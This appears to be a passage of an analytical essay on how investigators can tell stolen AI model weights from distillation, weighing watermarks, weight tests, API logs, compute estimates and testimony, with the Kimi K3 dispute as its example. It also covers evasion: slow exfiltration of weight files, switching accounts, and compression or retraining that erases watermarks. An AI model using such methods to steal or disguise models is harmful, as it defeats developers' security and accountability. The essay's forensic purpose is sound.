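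Here q_v is the stand-in's probability for the token, and g is the total probability it gives to favoured tokens. If "fast", "quick" and "rapid" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the key favours the last two, then g is 0.4. The adjustments are −0.24 for "fast", +0.18 for "quick" and +0.06 for "rapid". The method therefore concentrates its adjustments on words the student was already likely to use. Xu and colleagues report a better balance between detectability and text quality than with a standard watermark, in tests on students with about three billion weights. Unlike Anthropic's watermark, theirs changes how often the teacher uses each word, so strengthening the signal makes the answers worse.

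Watermarks can help separate distillation from theft, depending on where the company puts them. Anthropic's watermark comes from the way its service selects words, not from Claude's weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model with an ordinary random number generator and produce text without the watermark. A stolen copy would therefore normally show no watermark, so finding one in the suspect model's text is evidence of distillation.

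The company could put a different watermark in the weights themselves. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes one for models that have many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The company trains a few secret experts to favour certain words. To test a suspect text, it runs the text through its own model and checks where those experts would have acted. At a 1% false positive rate, this test detected 92.5% of texts on average across eight models. Detection fell to about 80% for text from a student distilled from the marked model, and to between 60% and 66% after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

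A watermark in the weights can't by itself distinguish theft from distillation, since both pass it on. But a company could add a second watermark, with a separate key, to the text its API returns. A model distilled through the API would then learn from text with both marks, whereas a stolen copy would produce only the one in the weights. Researchers would still need to check that the two marks don't interfere with each other.

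These watermarks are too recent to settle the dispute over Kimi K3. Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, a month after K3's release. When Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding American watermarks in Chinese models, he was probably not referring to Anthropic's. He could have meant Google's, which Google had already tested on some Gemini traffic, or used the word loosely for shared phrases and names.

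### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers from the lists, then trained another copy of the same model on them. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

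The trait usually failed to transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for why a shared starting point matters. If both models start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step by the student towards imitating the teacher's output, on any input, cannot move the student away from the teacher. The student therefore tends to acquire the teacher's other changes too. With different starting weights, training on the same text pushes the student in an unrelated direction.

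In theory, this could test for copied weights using only the suspect's text. The company would ask the suspect for number lists, train a copy of its own base model on them and check whether the copy acquired the suspect's unusual preferences. If it did, the suspect and the company's model might share a starting point. A model that was only distilled from the company's would have started from different weights, so its lists should not have this effect.

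For now, this is a worse test than the alternatives. The effect doesn't appear for every trait or model, even with a common starting point, so a negative result would mean little. The experiments also weren't designed to measure how often unrelated models would produce a false match. The mathematical result covers only small steps, but the suspect may have changed a great deal since it left the shared starting point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, apparently because they began from the same initialisation, so a positive result could indicate a shared ancestor rather than a direct copy. A company that wants to try the method should first test it on pairs of models whose history it knows.

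### What a positive result supports

The table gives the result we should expect from each test under each explanation. These are mostly inferences from how the tests work, since researchers have rarely compared copies of a model with models distilled from it. "Theft" here means theft without distillation.

| Test | Needs token probabilities? | Theft | Distillation | Leaked recipe | Convergence |
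|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of the last layer | Yes, for thousands of tokens | Match | No match | No match | No match |
| Training order | Yes, or estimates from text | Match | Probably no match | No match, unless the data order leaked | No match |
| Fingerprint prompts | Helpful | Match | Probably no match | No match | No match |
| One-word answers | No | Match if little changed | Possible match | Partial match | Partial match |
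| Planted password | No | Match | No match | No match, unless the secret leaked | No match |
| Shadow models | Helpful | Match | Match | Possible match | Possible match |
| Watermark in the service | No | No match | Match if enough answers carried it | No match | Unlikely match |
| Watermark in the weights | No | Match | Match | No match | Unlikely match |

A positive test for distillation doesn't exclude theft, because a rival may have done both. Suppose a watermark test detects 45% of distilled students and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. A positive result is then 450 times as likely if the rival distilled the model as if it didn't. But if thieves are as likely as other rivals to have distilled, the result doesn't change the probability of theft. A negative result is weak evidence about both distillation and theft, since the test misses 55% of distilled students.

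The tests for shared weights are more useful for investigating theft, provided the company also rules out a shared base model. Because there are eight tests to try, the company should choose the test and the threshold in advance.

### From laboratory models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used small models with known histories. The largest student in Chang and colleagues' main experiment had 8.2 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has about 330 times as many. The larger size might help an investigator, since larger models often memorise more, but the training differs more than the size. A laboratory student may be trained on 1,900 examples from one teacher and then tested immediately. A commercial model is trained on trillions of tokens, perhaps including answers from several competitors' models, and then undergoes long reinforcement learning. One competitor's answers may be a tiny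 part of that mixture, and Chang and colleagues failed to detect a watermark even when 10% of a much smaller dataset carried it.

Investigators also see less of a closed system, whose operator may add hidden instructions, conceal the model's reasoning or switch models without notice. Collecting enough text is probably affordable, since even 256 million tokens would cost only $1,280 at an assumed price of $5 per million. But a rival that noticed the test could block the account or have a different model answer. A failure to find a match would then be very weak evidence of innocence.

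Outsiders can't check a result that depends on the company's secret training order or watermark key, just as they can't check a private comparison of weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the training data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that a third party can repeat the calculation. Watermark keys are harder to share, since anyone with the key might be able to forge the watermark.

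Leading AI companies could find out how well the tests work on large models without accusing anybody. Anthropic, for example, could train several student models on different mixtures of data, some with Claude's answers and some without, and continue training a few copies of Claude. It could then give outside researchers API access to all of them under random names. The researchers' mistakes would show how often each test leads them to mistake a student for a copy or a copy for a student, which the published experiments on small models don't measure.

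## What do dates, computing budgets, logs and witnesses add?

Distillation requires outputs from the original model. If a rival's model matches one that a company has never released, distillation through the API is an unlikely explanation, however closely the answers agree. The match could still come from stolen weights, former staff or a leaked recipe, since none of these depends on a release.

The test needs two dates. The first is the earliest day outsiders could get the teacher's answers, which may be before the public release because companies often let selected customers try a model early. The second is the last day the rival could change the suspect model's weights, which comes before the launch because the rival has to test the finished model and set it up for customers. Distillation is possible only if the first date is earlier than the second, and the time between them limits how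 much the student could have learned.

Anthropic's Mythos models are good candidates for the test. Anthropic said in its September report that every distillation campaign it had found since February targeted publicly available models, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not public. If a rival's model shared an obscure trait with Mythos 5 alone, Anthropic would have good reason to investigate whether the Mythos 5 weights had been stolen.

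Anthropic would first have to check whether outsiders had gained access to Mythos anyway. Security Management reported in April that Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had done so. Anthropic would also have to check that its released models lack the trait, because one that shares a base model with Mythos 5, or that Anthropic distilled from it, could pass the trait on to a rival's model.

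### GPT-5 on the list of DeepSeek's teachers

Release dates contradict one claim in the advisory on Chinese distillation that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September. The agencies say that DeepSeek took data from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. Both releases came after that period and after R1, which the agencies date to early 2025.

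They may have made a mistake. For example, an analyst could have taken a list of every model DeepSeek ever queried and attached it to the wrong period. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has sold GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but nothing under those two names, which suggests that nobody checked the list carefully.

Alternatively, the agencies may have meant later versions of the two models. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, as thezvi describes in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*. It also released DeepSeek-V3.2 that year, according to the reference list of the benchmark paper *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026). GPT-5 could have been a teacher for V3.2 but not for the updated R1, which came out just over two months before GPT-5. This reading also requires the campaign to have continued well past mid-2025. Under either reading, at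 least one detail in the advisory is wrong or very loosely worded.

This makes the advisory less reliable about which model was distilled from which, including in its claim about Kimi K3. It doesn't clear DeepSeek, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both available before R1, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made accusations of their own.

### Five weeks between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The agencies say that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) gives 9 June 2026 as Fable 5's release date, and Fortune reported K3's launch on 16 July, which left 37 days to extract the data and train on it. Moonshot AI promised in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), to publish the weights by 27 July, so the published file could reflect up to 11 more days of training.

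In this time, Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's answers, filter them, train on them and test the result. Pre-training a model of K3's size normally takes months, so Fable's answers can have contributed very little to that stage. Post-training can be much faster. The research organisation LMSYS (2026) added a small set of weights to K3 and trained them for 12 hours, which raised K3's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. A model as strong as K3 would normally start well above 43.3%, so the run probably helped it use skills it already had, but it still shows that post-training can change a model's results within a day.

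Moonshot's own post-training was more elaborate. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company trained nine teacher models, covering three kinds of task at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one. Unless Moonshot repeated much of this work in June, Fable's answers could only have entered near the end, where they might have improved particular skills but can't have been the main source of K3's ability.

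K3 may have been nearly finished by then. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator, ChrisGPT, who claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May. Nobody has confirmed this, and a company can keep training a model while evaluating it.

In *Moonshot, Revisited*, Colville reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt concluded that Moonshot had trained K3 on data from an older Claude model but not from Fable 5. Greenblatt had written the first words of K3's answers himself and let the model continue. According to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, K3 then produced identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which ends in a date in November 2025.

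The identifiers are also evidence against theft. The real Claude models never use them to describe themselves, so an unaltered copy shouldn't either. K3 more likely learned them from text stored alongside Claude's answers, such as the labels that software adds to saved transcripts. However, evidence that K3 learned from one model doesn't rule out that it also learned from another, and Moonshot could have removed such labels from any data it took from Fable.

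Anthropic's September report gives the agencies' claim little support. Only one of the misuse cases it describes involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. That was a distillation case, presumably Zhipu's, since Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills and gave up because of the safeguards. Moonshot may have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, or the agencies may have information that Anthropic did not publish. The dates allow for that, but Moonshot would have had to obtain "significant" data from Fable and train on it very quickly.

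### Whether the rival had enough chips

Training takes a predictable amount of computation, so investigators can ask whether a rival could have trained its model at all. A common estimate for pre-training is:

operations = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, which in a mixture-of-experts model is only some of its weights, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

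Moonshot's earlier model K2 has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The estimate is therefore 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training takes 86,000 chip-days, or 43 days on 2,000 chips. A company with 2,000 such chips could have trained K2 without stealing anything, while a company with 50 would have needed almost five years.

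K3 has 104.2 billion active weights. If it trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, pre-training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. To fit that into the 37 days after Fable's release, Moonshot would have needed nearly 15,000 of these chips running nonstop, and pre-training would have taken up all 37 days.

These estimates can be far off when the developer has not published the model's details. Before Moonshot published K3's, the LessWrong forum discussion *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* included a guess of perhaps 65 billion active weights. Using that number would have made the estimate of K3's training computation almost 40% too low. The formula also leaves out the computation used for reinforcement learning, failed experiments and generating training data.

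The number of chips is even harder to establish. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, but NDTV's report of the claim includes no quantities. A company that rents chips abroad can have far more computing power than its purchases suggest. The investigator also needs to know how many chips the rival had when it trained the model. In its study of research budgets, Epoch AI matches each period of spending to models released a quarter later, because companies pay for most of the computation several months before a release.

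Suppose a model as good as the rival's would normally take 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but the rival's known chips could have performed only a tenth of that in the time available. Several ordinary factors could explain this suspicious shortfall. According to Moonshot's technical report, K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If the rival made a similar gain, saved half the remaining computation through distillation and had twice as many chips as anyone knew about, it would have had enough computing power to train the model.

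Better methods can't explain every shortfall in computing power. They let a company get a better model from the same computation, but training a model with N parameters on D tokens still takes about 6ND operations. If a rival publishes a model's size and the number of training tokens, and its chips couldn't have performed that many operations, then it had more chips than outsiders thought, misstated the number of tokens or did not train the weights from scratch. Even if it didn't train them from scratch, it may have started from an open-weight model rather than stolen weights.

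Finding that a rival had enough chips doesn't clear it either, since a company with plenty of computing power can still steal a model.

### What a provider's logs can show

API logs are the best evidence of distillation. They typically record the account, time, network address and model for each request, and may include the request and the answer. Working out who was behind the account is harder.

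Anthropic attributed the campaigns it reported in February using network addresses, server details and request metadata (information sent with a request, such as identifiers for the user or the software). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts sent traffic in synchronised patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through the metadata. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and server details, then checked the timing of the requests against the company's published product plans.

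Metadata that identifies senior staff is much stronger evidence than a network address or a match with a product schedule. A network address may belong to a proxy service with many customers, and Anthropic found one proxy network that mixed distillation requests with unrelated customer traffic. Several companies release models in any given month, so a match with a product schedule is weak evidence by itself. Somebody could have forged the staff metadata to frame Moonshot, but they would have had to do it across hundreds of accounts and millions of requests.

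Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists other signs that the agencies recommend looking for, such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. These signs can reveal a campaign but not who is running it, and operators also strip identifying details from their requests. Even a well-documented group of accounts can serve more than one company. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

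Logs sometimes show how the answers were used. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so its requests would have contained details of the training. Anthropic also says that three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) benefited from the harvested answers. Such details are better evidence of training than a count of requests. However, Anthropic has published its conclusions but not the logs, so outsiders have to trust its account.

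### How a documented campaign changes the odds of theft

When two causes can produce the same effect, evidence of one gives us less reason to infer the other. Statisticians call this explaining away. If the pavement is wet and we learn that a street-cleaning truck has just passed, rain becomes less likely, although it may have rained as well.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works for a resemblance between two models. Of 10,000 rivals, 200 stole the weights and 4,000 distilled the model, and 80 of these did both. The resemblance appears in 90% of the rivals that stole weights, 70% of those that only distilled and 20% of those that did neither.

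| What the investigator knows | Rivals that fit | Thieves among them | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| The models resemble each other | 4,100 | 180 | 4.4% |
| They resemble each other, and the rival distilled | 2,816 | 72 | 2.6% |
| They resemble each other, and the rival did not distil | 1,284 | 108 | 8.4% |

The resemblance more than doubles the probability of theft from its initial 2%. Proof of distillation then removes most of the increase, but the probability stays above 2%.

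This example assumes that distillers are no more likely than other rivals to steal weights. That may be wrong, since a company that uses stolen credit cards and fake accounts to get a model's answers might also be willing to steal its weights. If 160 of the 200 thieves had also distilled the model, proof of distillation would raise the probability of theft from 4.4% to 5.1%. So the same logs can slightly raise or lower the probability of theft, depending on how likely one thinks distillers are to steal.

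Distillation also explains only similarities that the student could have learned from the teacher's answers. If the logs contain only coding requests but the two models share an odd way of writing poetry, the logged requests are a poor explanation for it, though the rival might have bought other transcripts. Distillation doesn't explain matching hidden units in the two weight files unless the student started from the teacher's weights.

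### Records of a copied file

Weight theft may not show up in API logs, but it can leave evidence elsewhere in the company's systems. Storage logs may show who opened the weight file, and network logs may show how much data left the company's network and where it went. A transfer of two terabytes from the storage server to an unfamiliar address would be a serious warning, especially if the weight file were that size.

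A careful thief can make the transfer much less obvious by sending the data slowly. Two terabytes sent over 90 days is about 22 gigabytes a day, or two megabits a second, which is less than a typical high-definition video stream. An intruder could also delete the logs, and an employee could carry the file out on a disk.

A large transfer can also be innocent, because companies back up their models and copy them to the cloud services that run them. The investigator therefore has to rule out every authorised transfer. If the data was encrypted, the network log records its size and destination but not its contents. Even proof that the weights left the company doesn't show that a particular rival received or used them. In the trade secret case against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, records of his uploads helped to prove that he took the files, but they couldn't show what anyone did with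 the files later.

Finding the file on a rival's computers would close much of this gap. The investigator can compare the recovered file's cryptographic hash with that of the company's original. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so a match means the files are identical. Changing even one weight changes the hash completely, so if the hashes differ, the investigator should compare the weights themselves.

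The version of the file can help show when the theft happened. Companies save many intermediate copies during training, and most of these never leave the training system. If the recovered file matches a copy that was deleted after one week, the thief must have taken it during that week, or later from a backup. The company can then check who had access.

A rival found with a copy of the weights may never have built a product on them, so investigators still have to compare the recovered file with the model the rival sells. Somebody could also have planted the file, and the dates stored with it are easy to change, so investigators need to record how they found it and who has handled it since. If the weights had already leaked onto the internet, the rival could have downloaded them there without taking part in the original theft.

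### Witnesses and intelligence

An employee of the rival might know how it got the weights, who approved the plan and which product used them. Tests on the finished model can't show any of this. The most useful witnesses saw the events themselves and can give details that others can check, such as a file name, a date or the server that held the copy. If the investigator finds a file of the right size on that server, the case no longer depends on the witness's honesty alone.

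Without such details, testimony is easy to misjudge. Former employees may have a grudge, hope for a reward or repeat something they heard from a colleague. They may also use words loosely. "We used Claude to build it" could mean that they copied its weights, trained on its answers or asked it to write code. "We stole their model" is also ambiguous, because officials have called distillation theft.

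Denials from inside a company have similar problems. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, met three of Moonshot's senior researchers in Beijing in April 2026 and came away doubting the claim that they could not innovate on their own. But the meeting lasted only an hour, and Colville thought Moonshot was on a "charm offensive". Colville also warned that nothing said there settled whether the company had distilled Claude. Good researchers can work for a company that also distils or steals, and they may not know everything it does.

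Intelligence agencies can learn things that neither the company nor a court can easily see, for example by intercepting messages or recruiting somebody inside the rival. Kratsios's statement about K3 seems to draw on such information. He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distillation that let it "quickly switch between multiple methods of access" to avoid detection. A source inside Moonshot could have supplied this specific detail, but so could an American company that had watched the requests move from one set of accounts to another.

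The government has not published the evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers criticised it for this within days. Secrecy can be justified, since publishing an intercepted message may reveal how the agency got it. But readers can't tell whether the claim rests on a copied document, a single informant or an analyst's inference, and the errors in the September advisory are a reason not to assume the evidence is strong.

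Readers of the advisory also can't tell how many independent sources support it. Anthropic says that it shares what it learns with the authorities, so some of the agencies' claims may come from Anthropic's own logs. For those claims, the advisory and Anthropic's report would be the same evidence published twice. An official could help by stating how many independent sources support a claim and whether any had direct access, without naming them.

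The American officials who have accused Moonshot over K3 describe distillation, even when they call it theft. They have not publicly claimed that Moonshot copied Claude's weights. An agency with evidence of copied weights might announce it, because that would be a far more serious charge, or might keep quiet to protect its source. The lack of a public accusation is therefore only weak evidence that Moonshot did not steal the weights.

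## When does weight theft look exactly like something else?

Evidence can separate two explanations only if they predict different things. If you know that two numbers add up to seven, they could be three and four or five and two, and hearing the total again won't tell you which. Seeing one of the numbers would. Two accounts of how a rival built its model are observationally equivalent if every possible observation, E, of the available kind is equally probable under both:

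P(E | account 1) = P(E | account 2)

The likelihood ratio is then exactly one, so more evidence of the same kind can't favour one account over the other. In practice the ratio may be slightly above one. If each answer from the suspect model favoured theft by a factor of 1.02, an investigator starting from even odds would need about 350 independent answers to reach odds of 1,000 to one, and answers from a single model are rarely independent.

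### A stolen model used as a private teacher

A rival could run stolen weights on its own computers, train a new model on the stolen model's answers and release only the new one. The new model starts from its own initialisation, so weight tests correctly show that its weights are independent of the stolen model's. Distillation tests correctly identify the stolen model as its teacher. An investigator would get the same two results if the rival had collected the answers through the API.

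Better versions of these tests wouldn't show whether a student model learned from a stolen copy or through the API, because the stolen copy has the same weights as the model behind the API and gives the same answers with the same probabilities. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) tests whether a student learned from a particular teacher, using image classifiers and image generators. A positive result doesn't show who was running the teacher. Detection may also be less reliable if the teacher had only limited influence on the student, according to the paper.

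The main difference is in the API logs. A rival with its own copy of the weights doesn't need the API, so the company may find little or no traffic from that rival. But this is only a hint of theft, because the company would also find little traffic if the rival had bought transcripts, used accounts that the company hasn't linked to it, or reached the model through another company's service.

Someone who steals the weights can also read the reasoning traces that the provider's service hides. If a student model closely reproduced the teacher's hidden reasoning, theft would be somewhat more likely, but not proven, because researchers have also extracted hidden reasoning through APIs.

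### Stolen weights studied only for their methods

A weight file reveals a model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers, but not the learning rates or the experiments that failed. A rival could copy the architecture from a stolen file and train its own model from scratch, without using the stolen model's answers. Weight tests and distillation tests should then both be negative. The two models would still share a design, but a leaked document or a former employee could explain that equally well.

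Theft is usually the less likely explanation, because a method is much easier to take than a weight file. But a thief who took the file for another reason might still study it.

The rival's code could help identify the source. If it uses the same unusual sequence of learning rates as the company's code, that sequence probably didn't come from the weight file, which doesn't contain learning rates. If the code contains a number that the company's model learned in training and that appears only in the finished weights, somebody probably had access to the weight file. An outsider can't check either detail without the rival's records.

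### Copies changed so much that tests lose power

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real copy. When a test finds no match, the likelihood ratio for copying is:

ratio = (1 − power) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

If a test has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a power of 99%, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.01, so it cuts the odds of copying by a factor of about 100. If heavy modification reduces the power to 50%, a negative result only halves the odds. If the power falls to 0.1%, the ratio is one, and the test can no longer distinguish a copy from an independent model.

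The best weight tests are far from that point on the models researchers have tried. Zhu and colleagues could still match blocks of Llama 2-7B with those of a version that other researchers had pruned to 1.3 billion weights. They also tested StripedHyena-Nous-7B, whose developers took some of its layers from Mistral-7B, and found that the two models probably share an embedding table and some attention matrices. However, they challenged their test by retraining only one layer at a time from scratch, so it is unclear how well it would work on a model with most of its layers replaced. A rival that replaced most of the layers would have to do much of the training itself, so the theft would save it less.

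Watermarks in the weights fade sooner. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, te Lintelo and colleagues could still detect theirs in 60% to 66% of texts, compared with 17% to 39% for two older schemes. Detection of the newer watermark fell mostly in the first 500 steps, then levelled off.

Modifying a distilled model can also hide the distillation. When Chang and colleagues compressed their student models to four bits per weight, the share they detected at a 1% false positive rate fell from 95% to 25%, with a key that used three preceding tokens. The compression also badly damaged the students, whose average score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 45%. By contrast, further training on other reasoning data cut detection to 1% while raising the score by 2.4 points. An older detector with access to the weights and the original training transcripts still identified 95% of these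 further-trained students. Examining a rival's weights can therefore reveal distillation that the model's answers no longer show.

### Innocent models that look stolen

A weight test can also lead to a false accusation of theft. It will flag two products built on the same open-weight base model, and it can't distinguish this shared origin from one company copying the other's weights.

An investigator who has the base model can look at what each company changed. Here is a toy example with four weights:

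| Model | Weights | Change from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight base | 2.0, 5.0, 1.0, 4.0 | |
| Company's model | 2.3, 5.1, 0.8, 4.0 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0 |
| Innocent rival | 1.9, 5.3, 1.0, 4.2 | −0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.2 |
| Rival that copied | 2.3, 5.2, 0.8, 4.1 | 0.3, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 |

Both rivals' weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the company's. If we compare only how each model's weights changed from the shared base model, the similarity is zero for the innocent rival and 0.94 for the one that copied. Real cases won't separate this neatly, because fine-tuning on similar data may change both models' weights in a similar direction. The investigator should measure how similar these changes usually are by comparing models that different developers fine-tuned from the same base.

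Shared data can mislead tests that look for traces of a private dataset. One such test, dataset inference, checks whether a suspect model seems to have learned from the owner's training examples. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes an experiment that split a standard image dataset into two halves and trained a separate model on each. Dataset inference confidently classified the second model as stolen from the first, although they shared no training images. *Holmes* (2025) reports similar errors with fine-tuned image models, probably because the models learned similar features from similar images. Two companies may also have data in common because they bought it from the same vendor, according to the 2022 paper. Weight tests based on initialisation don't have this problem.

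An accuser can also cause a false match deliberately. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a dishonest developer who registers a fingerprint that independently trained models are likely to match. The developer can't tailor the fingerprint to a particular rival after registering it, but registration doesn't show that the fingerprint is unique. An examiner should therefore test it on models known to have been trained independently. *DistDNA* (2026) warns that false attribution is especially likely to do harm when the true source is missing from the comparison group, and says that accused companies need a way to contest the result.

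### A positive distillation test with little logged traffic

Consider a rival whose model resembles the company's. A distillation test is positive, a weight test finds that the models are independent, and the company can link only a few thousand API requests to the rival. The weight test makes it unlikely that the released model is a modified copy, unless the rival changed it very heavily. A leaked recipe alone doesn't explain the distillation result. Several explanations are still possible:

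| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The few thousand answers were enough | The resemblance is limited to the subjects of those requests |
| The rival used accounts that the company hasn't identified | Payment records or metadata link more accounts to the rival |
| The rival bought transcripts or used another company's service | Sales records, or passages that match other customers' logged answers |
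| The rival learned from a third model that had been trained on the company's answers | The rival's model resembles the third model more closely |
| The rival used stolen weights as a private teacher | A copied file, records of its transfer, or traits found only in an unreleased model |
| The distillation test gave a false positive | Independent models trained on similar data also test positive |

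The first explanation is more plausible than it may sound, since the Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 used only about 5,000 of its answers.

Matching passages could help to show whether a rival trained its model on bought transcripts of the company's service or on the output of a stolen copy. A stolen copy generates new answers, which will rarely repeat a long logged answer word for word, even when the prompt is the same. If the model gave each token in a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, the chance of it repeating the whole answer would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. A rival's model that repeated several such answers from the company's logs would almost certainly have learned from text that the company's service produced. The test works only if the company keeps the answers it gives customers and the rival's model memorised some of them. It also can't rule out that the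 rival stole the weights as well.

Missing traffic is stronger evidence of theft when the company is good at identifying rivals' accounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 rivals have these test results, and that 980 learned from answers produced by the company's service while 20 learned only from a stolen copy. If the company finds little traffic from 30% of the first group and 90% of the second, that leaves 294 and 18 rivals, and the probability that one of them learned only from a stolen copy rises from 2% to about 6%. If it finds little traffic from only 3% of the first group, the probability rises to 38%.

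### Secrets planted before a theft

A company can prepare for these cases by planting a secret password or watermark in its model before anyone steals it. This is most helpful for avoiding false accusations. If the company adds the secret after downloading an open-weight base model, an innocent rival that used the same base won't have it. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that uses only about 60 training examples. Across 11 language models, no planted secret worked on a model that didn't contain it. With an earlier method, clean models gave false responses up to 42% of the time, so a company should still test its secret on models that don't contain it.

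Te Lintelo and colleagues show why those models should include close relatives. They set a detection threshold using only text from the original, unmarked model, aiming for a 1% false positive rate. The threshold wrongly flagged 3.2% to 4.5% of texts from innocent fine-tuned versions of two models. When they added text from such relatives and other sources to the calibration, the false positive rate for innocent fine-tuned versions averaged 0.9% across eight models.

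A planted secret, such as a password or watermark, gives investigators another trace to look for in heavily modified copies, though further training can weaken it too. It doesn't help when a rival studies the weights and then trains from scratch, because the new model doesn't inherit the secret. For that case, the company could keep one meaningless setting with the weight file and a different one in its internal documents. Finding either setting in the rival's code would point to the source it came from.

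A student can learn a watermark from its teacher's ordinary answers, though it is unlikely to learn a password from them. Te Lintelo and colleagues' test flagged about 80% of texts from students of watermarked models and at most 1.4% of texts from students of the unmarked models.

A student distilled through the API would pick up that mark too, so the company needs a second watermark that only its service adds. A student of a stolen copy would lack the second mark. Chang and colleagues trained 50 students on unmarked answers from their teacher, and their test for the service's watermark flagged none of them.

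Finding only the mark from the weights isn't conclusive, because the test for the service's mark may have missed it. The table continues the example with 294 rivals that learned from the service and 18 that learned from a stolen copy, and shows how many would test negative for the service's mark.

| Share of service-trained students the test detects | Service-trained rivals remaining | Rivals with a stolen teacher remaining | Probability of a stolen teacher |
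|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no watermark) | 294 | 18 | 6% |
| 45% | 162 | 18 | 10% |
| 79% | 62 | 18 | 23% |
| 99% | 3 | 18 | 86% |

At Chang and colleagues' overall detection rates, 45% with the three-token key and 79% with the one-token key, theft wouldn't be the likelier explanation here. A 99% rate may be achievable in some cases, since with the one-token key they detected every student built on 13 of their 24 starting models. Most of the students they missed had failed to learn the task, which is less likely to be true of a rival's successful product. But that product would probably have had much more training afterwards, which could hide the mark.

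Old transcripts would also lack the service's watermark. If a rival trained a model on Claude's answers from July 2026, before Anthropic introduced its watermark, the model could test negative for the watermark even though the rival hadn't stolen any weights.
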